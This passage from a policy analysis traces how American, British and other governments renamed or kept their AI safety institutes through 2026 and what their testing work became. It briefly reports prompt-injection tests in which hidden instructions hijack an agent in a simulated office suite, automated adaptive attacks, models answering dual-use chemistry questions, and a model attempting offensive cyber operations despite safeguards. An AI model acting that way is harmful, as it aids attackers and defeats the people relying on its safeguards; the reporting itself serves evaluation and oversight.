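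This second renaming appears to have changed only the label. In June 2025, NIST (2025) introduced the institute as industry's main point of contact for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". The current text has the same sentence with "commercial SI systems". The institute's first task was reworded in a similar way, with one other small edit. The 2025 version, reproduced by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while the current one refers only to "NIST staff". The replacement is incomplete, since the institute's research blog, on the same page, still discusses "AI evaluations".

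The order did not change the legal definition of AI, and the new term covers spam filters as well as frontier models. The names alone could wrongly suggest that the institute had moved from ordinary AI to machines far more intelligent than people.

### More models to test

The institute's work under Trump has been mostly testing. A March 2026 presentation to NIST's advisers described evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, much like those of 2024 (NIST, 2026). The institute had also developed new ways to test agents. Staff built a copy of a Google office suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent working there. Another system generates attacks automatically, keeps and varies those that work, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. A fixed list of attacks tends to make a model look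 more secure than it is against an attacker who adapts.

The institute also gained access to more companies' models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), and the tests were to take place in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had taken part under Biden, renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that all five major American developers were now taking part.

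One safety project has continued under all three of the institute's names. The data company Scale AI announced a partnership with the institute in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and published the first result in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

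### Less control over the results

Several events in 2026 weakened the institute even as its access grew. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, and replaced him within days with Chris Fall. The department said it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the formalities, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. But the Washington Post, as summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

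Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held the post in mid-August.

An executive order of 2 June affected the institute's authority more directly. It called for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead this process, and that the head of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. NIST is only consulted. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) points out that a draft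 from May provided for consulting NIST's director directly, while the final order does so through the Commerce Secretary.

The order also asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers by 1 August, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Participating companies can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines.

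A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The newspaper did not name its sources, and the White House did not confirm the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, added that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

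If there was a pause, it was short or incomplete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. In July the American and British institutes jointly reported on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But the case for keeping results secret is strongest for unreleased American models, so the public may still learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models while hearing less about the most capable American ones.

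Even the reports on Chinese models have narrowed. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with China, complained to Lutnick in August that the latest ones no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The administration's own Action Plan had asked for such findings, at least where publishing them was appropriate, so the omission shows that the work can depart from the written mandate as well as from the name.

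Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the administration sidelined the institute and that American vetting of models has little influence on real outcomes. It also notes that in May the Commerce Department removed a web page about the three new testing agreements without explanation. The institute has some Republican support. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote that more of its research would strengthen American developers (*CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026)). He sent copies to the Treasury Secretary and the head of the National Security Agency, two of the officials the order had given the leading role.

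### A bill to give the institute a legal basis

Congress could make the institute harder to sideline by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The version in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the institute's budget for 2024/25. Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill would also let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms and pay them as much as the vice president.

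The bill is closer to the original institute than Lutnick's mandate is. It covers the reliability of AI systems and research on interpretability, or how a model arrives at its answers. It also allows the institute to share information and exchange staff with its counterparts abroad, except those in countries that American law treats as adversaries. It does not task the institute with guarding against foreign regulation.

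In other respects, the law would leave the institute weak. Companies would still choose whether to let it test their models, and no government could use the information they provided to regulate them. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so an order to stop publishing them would be legal. The law would also expire after five years.

The body appears as the Center for AI Security and Innovation throughout the main text, but as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the table of contents.

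### The Network and the consortium

The Network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025, six months after the American institute changed its own name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that a draft document described the Network's change as a "re-focus" of its priorities. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents it as a move from a narrower concern with safety institutions to rigorous and comparable measurement.

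The new name's emphasis on measurement fit the Network's existing work fairly well, since all three of its joint exercises had been about how to test models. The old name had become inaccurate because neither of the two founding institutes was still called a safety institute. The change also had a diplomatic advantage, because an American administration that disliked the word "safety" could more easily stay in a group devoted to science. No member has said publicly that this was the reason for the change.

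Choosing Britain as coordinator probably affected the work more than the name did. Britain took over from the United States and now helps guide the members' shared methods. The British government has not told its institute to resist foreign regulation, so other members have less reason to suspect its motives.

NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups in May 2026, when the AI Safety Institute Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The Action Plan had used the shorter name ten months earlier. According to The National, NIST said the name should reflect "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. NIST also said the consortium would continue "some of its previous work", which implies that it would stop the rest. But all six of its new task groups deal with measurement and evaluation, so members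 who joined to help design tests still have substantial work to do.

### New words or a narrower purpose

Governments may have changed the words and kept much the same tests, or they may have narrowed what the institutes were for.

For Britain, the first reading fits better. The institute's mandate no longer includes bias, and it has gained partners in defence and policing, but its published research covers more subjects than the 2025 announcement did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The best argument for the second reading is that work on bias might have grown if Kyle had not ruled it out, and nobody can measure by how much. Records of staff and spending by subject, before and after February 2025, would help show how much the institute gave up.

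The American evidence is more mixed. The institute still tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and does so for more companies, which supports the first reading. But its stated purpose has changed. In its March presentation, NIST listed five focus areas for the institute. Two concern the spread of American AI at home and abroad, one concerns tracking competition with China, and one concerns protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the fifth, the secure deployment of American AI, resembles the original purpose. The list may partly describe old work in terms that a new administration likes. However, the institute's project on standards for AI agents combines security research with promoting American leadership in international standards bodies (NIST), so the work also reflects some of the new purpose.

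The most important American change is in who uses the results, which neither reading accounts for. An institute can run the same tests as before and have less influence if other agencies set the thresholds and officials decide what the public may read. An executive order made that change a year after the institute dropped "safety" from its name, and did not rename it again.

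## Whether other countries followed the change

By June 2025 both Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the American government had also told its institute to guard against foreign regulation. Every other government with an institute then had to choose whether to follow, even if it chose by doing nothing. This choice is better evidence of a government's motives than its original decision to set up an institute, because the two leaders had gone in different directions and a government that wanted to copy one had to decide which.

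### What each explanation predicts

If governments had founded institutes mainly to resemble respected countries, they should have adopted the new names fairly soon, one by one, and without giving reasons of their own. If they were coordinating, the shared body should have changed first, after its members agreed on new wording, and no member should have moved far ahead of it. If they were learning from the leaders, they should have changed only what the leaders' reasons or results gave them cause to change, which might be the testing programme rather than the name, and officials should be able to point to what persuaded them.

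A common shock, such as a sudden improvement in AI models' hacking skills, would push institutes towards security work at about the same time, whatever Britain called its own institute.

It is hard to tell why a government kept its institute's name. It may have considered the British change and rejected it, or may never have thought about it. It may even have kept "safety" because most of its peers had, which would itself be imitation.

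### Names, mandates and work

The table covers February 2025 to late 2026 and lists each institute's name, government mandate, and actual work separately.

| Jurisdiction | Name | Mandate | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Kept "safety" | Same three roles on paper, with a plan to add tests for misuse and threats to national security | Mostly guides and tools, with a security team |
| South Korea | Kept "safety" | In law, in force since January 2026 | Agents, cyberattacks and weapons, and public reports of harm |
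| Singapore | Kept "safety" | No change found | Agents, languages and whole AI systems |
| Canada | Kept "safety" | No change found, but new money in 2026 | Research and testing methods |
| France | Kept *sécurité*, which covers both meanings | No change found | Testing methods |
| India | Kept "safety" | No change found | Not shown |
| Australia | Chose "safety" in November 2025 | Monitoring risks and advising on law | Joint tests of agents, including cybersecurity |
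| Germany | *Sicherheit*, translated both ways | Cybersecurity first, broader subjects later | Began in August 2026 |
| EU | Kept "AI Office", with a "Safety" unit | Enforcement powers from August 2026 | Model evaluation and a code of practice |

Japan's government noticed the renamings. In its April 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office described foreign institutes under a heading about their emphasis on "security" and "standards". Officials wrote that Britain was shifting its focus from the transparency, robustness and reliability of models towards their use in cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime, and that the United States was moving towards competitiveness and national security.

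They kept the name of Japan's institute but proposed changing its work in much the same ways. They admitted that the institute had not checked models for backdoors, a task they also listed among the American institute's new priorities. They wanted it to test whether new models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, starting with models from companies that had signed cooperation agreements, as Anthropic had in October 2025. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, including its ability to assess security as well as safety.

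The Japanese institute, which now abbreviates its name to J-AISI, has so far hardly changed how it describes itself. In a July 2026 presentation (J-AISI, 2026), it described its role in supporting the government in almost the same words as two years earlier, though it now has a security team.

South Korea's institute has broadened its work, whereas Britain announced a narrower focus when it renamed its institute. The South Korean institute's director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, described its work in an interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). He wants cyber tests to cover a whole attack, from finding a weakness to reaching the target, instead of separate puzzles. The institute has evaluated models from a government programme to build Korean foundation models. It also plans to open a website, perhaps in early 2027, where the public can report harm from AI.

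South Korea's institute does security work under a name that includes "safety", and some of that work involves the United States directly. In January 2026 it hosted a four-day exchange convened by the US State Department on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Korea AISI reported that participants also visited South Korea's defence research agency.

South Korea's institute has few people for its workload. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) counted six technical evaluators in South Korea, compared with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain. The gap is large even though the British figure probably includes all staff, since Japan's Cabinet Office counted about 200 employees there, of whom 90 were specialists.

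Singapore shows little sign of turning towards weapons or national security. Its institute still concentrates on AI agents and languages. Its work on fraud and data leaks fits Singapore's earlier interest in whether products are trustworthy, though it could also count as security work.

Japan and South Korea have also begun to work together more closely, without renaming their institutes. The institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026).

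India and France had announced their institutes two weeks before Britain renamed its own, and both kept their names. India's institute has done too little public work to show whether its priorities changed. The AI Act sets the tasks of the EU's AI Office, so British or American announcements could hardly change them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in the renamed Network's series, still refers to the office's "Safety Unit".

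### The two governments that chose late

Australia and Germany announced their institutes after Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of theirs, so they had nothing to rename. Australia still chose the word for its institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped it and almost six months after the United States did. The Australian government had also used it that July, when the Network's directors met in Vancouver. It described the meeting as advancing "AI safety science" and traced the work back to the Seoul Statement.

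Australia's choice of the older name, "safety", is the clearest evidence against the idea that followers copy whatever the leader does. But Australia may have been copying other countries. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India all had "safety" institutes by then, so that was still the usual name. The Canadian AI Safety Institute lists a memorandum with Australia on "artificial intelligence safety collaboration", which suggests that both countries were comfortable with the word.

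Germany is a better case for following Britain, because it took the British institute as its model and started with cybersecurity. Writers in English have called the German body both a "security" institute and a "safety and security" institute, but according to Pralle and colleagues it covers both subjects, with one host agency responsible for security and the other for safety. Germany therefore adopted Britain's new emphasis on security without giving up safety. But it had also just been through the alarm over Claude Mythos, which would have put cybersecurity first anyway.

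### Canada's "security partnership"

On 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 agreement, the Science of AI Safety Partnership, as an "AI security partnership". The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has not changed its name, promises in the new agreement to keep working with the UK AI Security Institute. Both governments published the same text, in the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

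Under the partnership, the governments will develop compatible security standards, so that each country can recognize good practice in the other, and look for areas that need international standards. They will share more information about AI security, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient. Their experts will regularly discuss what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods.

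The two governments will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The text sets no budget or deadline, and it does not guarantee Canada the results of British tests on unreleased models. The use of Five Eyes channels is probably the most valuable part. Most other members of the Network, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Kenya, cannot use these channels because they are outside the alliance.

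Canada accepted Britain's word, "security", in a document the two countries wrote together, but it still uses "safety". The same document says that Solomon had gathered ministers in September to cooperate on "AI safety". A few days later he was talking to foreign counterparts about a new AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In November, Canada signed a declaration with both words in its title, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

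The institute's domestic programme does not look like a copy of Britain's either. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that the government promised C$50 million to expand the institute, the same sum as in 2024, for work on emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for parliament, describes the institute as still relying on the country's research community, including its three national AI institutes. Canada could have renamed its institute when it announced the new money, but did not.

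### Could they have changed their names?

One objection to this test is that some governments had nothing to change. The French and German names already cover security, and the European AI Office never had "safety" or "security" in its name. These three cases provide almost no evidence of whether governments copy labels.

Some countries may have kept their institutes' names because renaming takes time. Britain could rename its institute with an announcement because no statute had created it. South Korea's institute appears in the AI Basic Act, so parliament would probably have to approve a new official name. This is a good explanation for South Korea but a poor one for Singapore, where a regulator designated the institute, and for Canada, which, like Britain, has no law on its institute.

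Japan is in between. Its Cabinet Office wants to share responsibility for the institute with the ministries that now supervise it, and says this would require a change in the law. But officials spent months reconsidering the institute's mission, staff and budget, and nothing in their plan suggests they wanted to rename it but had to wait.

By December 2026, almost 22 months had passed since Britain's change. A few governments might still rename their institutes, but delay cannot explain every name that stayed the same.

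### Would security work have grown anyway?

The more serious objection is that any competent institute would have paid more attention to cyberattacks in 2026, even if Britain had kept calling its own a safety institute, because AI models became much better at them that year. According to iNews24, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of South Korea's national AI strategy committee, gave this kind of reason in August, saying that the direct links between AI and national security had become more important since Mythos. South Korea's institute analysed news from May to July 2026 and found that "AI agents" and "Mythos" had entered its list of leading topics for the first time, though it cautions that this partly reflects which news it monitors. The British–Canadian text also refers to a joint warning about fast-changing cyber risks that the Five Eyes countries issued in June.

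China offers some support for this explanation. It does not belong to the Network and had no reason to follow a British renaming, but its officials also became more openly worried about AI risks in 2026.

Mythos cannot explain all of the changes, because some came before it. The exchange on weapons in South Korea took place in late January 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic announced the model, and Japan's prime minister had called for stronger AI security in December 2025. An earlier event may have influenced Japan, since the Cabinet Office's plan includes Anthropic's November 2025 report on a spying campaign in which AI did all but 10% to 20% of the work. The report appears a page or two after the plan's account of the British and American changes, so officials knew about both. The published plan does not show which came first in their thinking, though drafts might.

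### Which predictions survive

The prediction that followers would take over the leaders' new names does badly. Without South Korea, whose law names its institute, and the three bodies whose names could not show a change, five cases remain: Japan, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia. None adopted either leader's new label. If each had independently had a probability *q* of doing so, the probability that none would is

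(1 − *q*)⁵.

If *q* is 50%, the chance that all five governments would keep their names is about 3%, so a strong tendency to copy names is unlikely. If *q* is 20%, the chance is about 33%, so a weak tendency could easily have gone unnoticed. The chance falls below 5% only if *q* is above about 45%. Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the five governments did not decide independently. All except India met in the same Network, and each could see that the others were keeping their names. If they were all waiting for one another, the five cases provide little more evidence than one would.

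The evidence also doesn't count against a different kind of imitation, in which a government does what most of its peers do. The original institutes may still have been copies, since governments might have imitated Britain in 2024 and then stopped once they had staff, budgets and projects of their own to protect.

Coordination is a better explanation. The Network dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" in December 2025, while its members' own institutes kept their names. *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the change followed calls led by Britain, and that the head of South Korea's institute saw it mainly as a way to adjust the group's priorities to fast-moving technology. Ten months later, Canada accepted "security" in its agreement with Britain. In both cases, governments changed the wording they shared but kept the names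 of their own institutes. But these are only two examples, and Britain pushed for the first and co-wrote the second. They could as easily show that partners went along out of politeness, because the word matters more to Britain than to them.

There is modest evidence that other countries learned from the leaders. Japan studied what the leaders had changed and adopted parts of the work but not the new name, as a government that was learning would. But no official in any of the nine jurisdictions has publicly said that a particular British or American result persuaded them to change an institute's mandate, and the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026 might have been enough to persuade them.

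It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the leaders' new names did not spread to existing institutes. It is moderately likely that shared texts changed more readily than national ones, and much less certain why the work moved towards security. Japan may provide more evidence, because its government will have to decide again what to call its institute if it amends the law to reorganise it.
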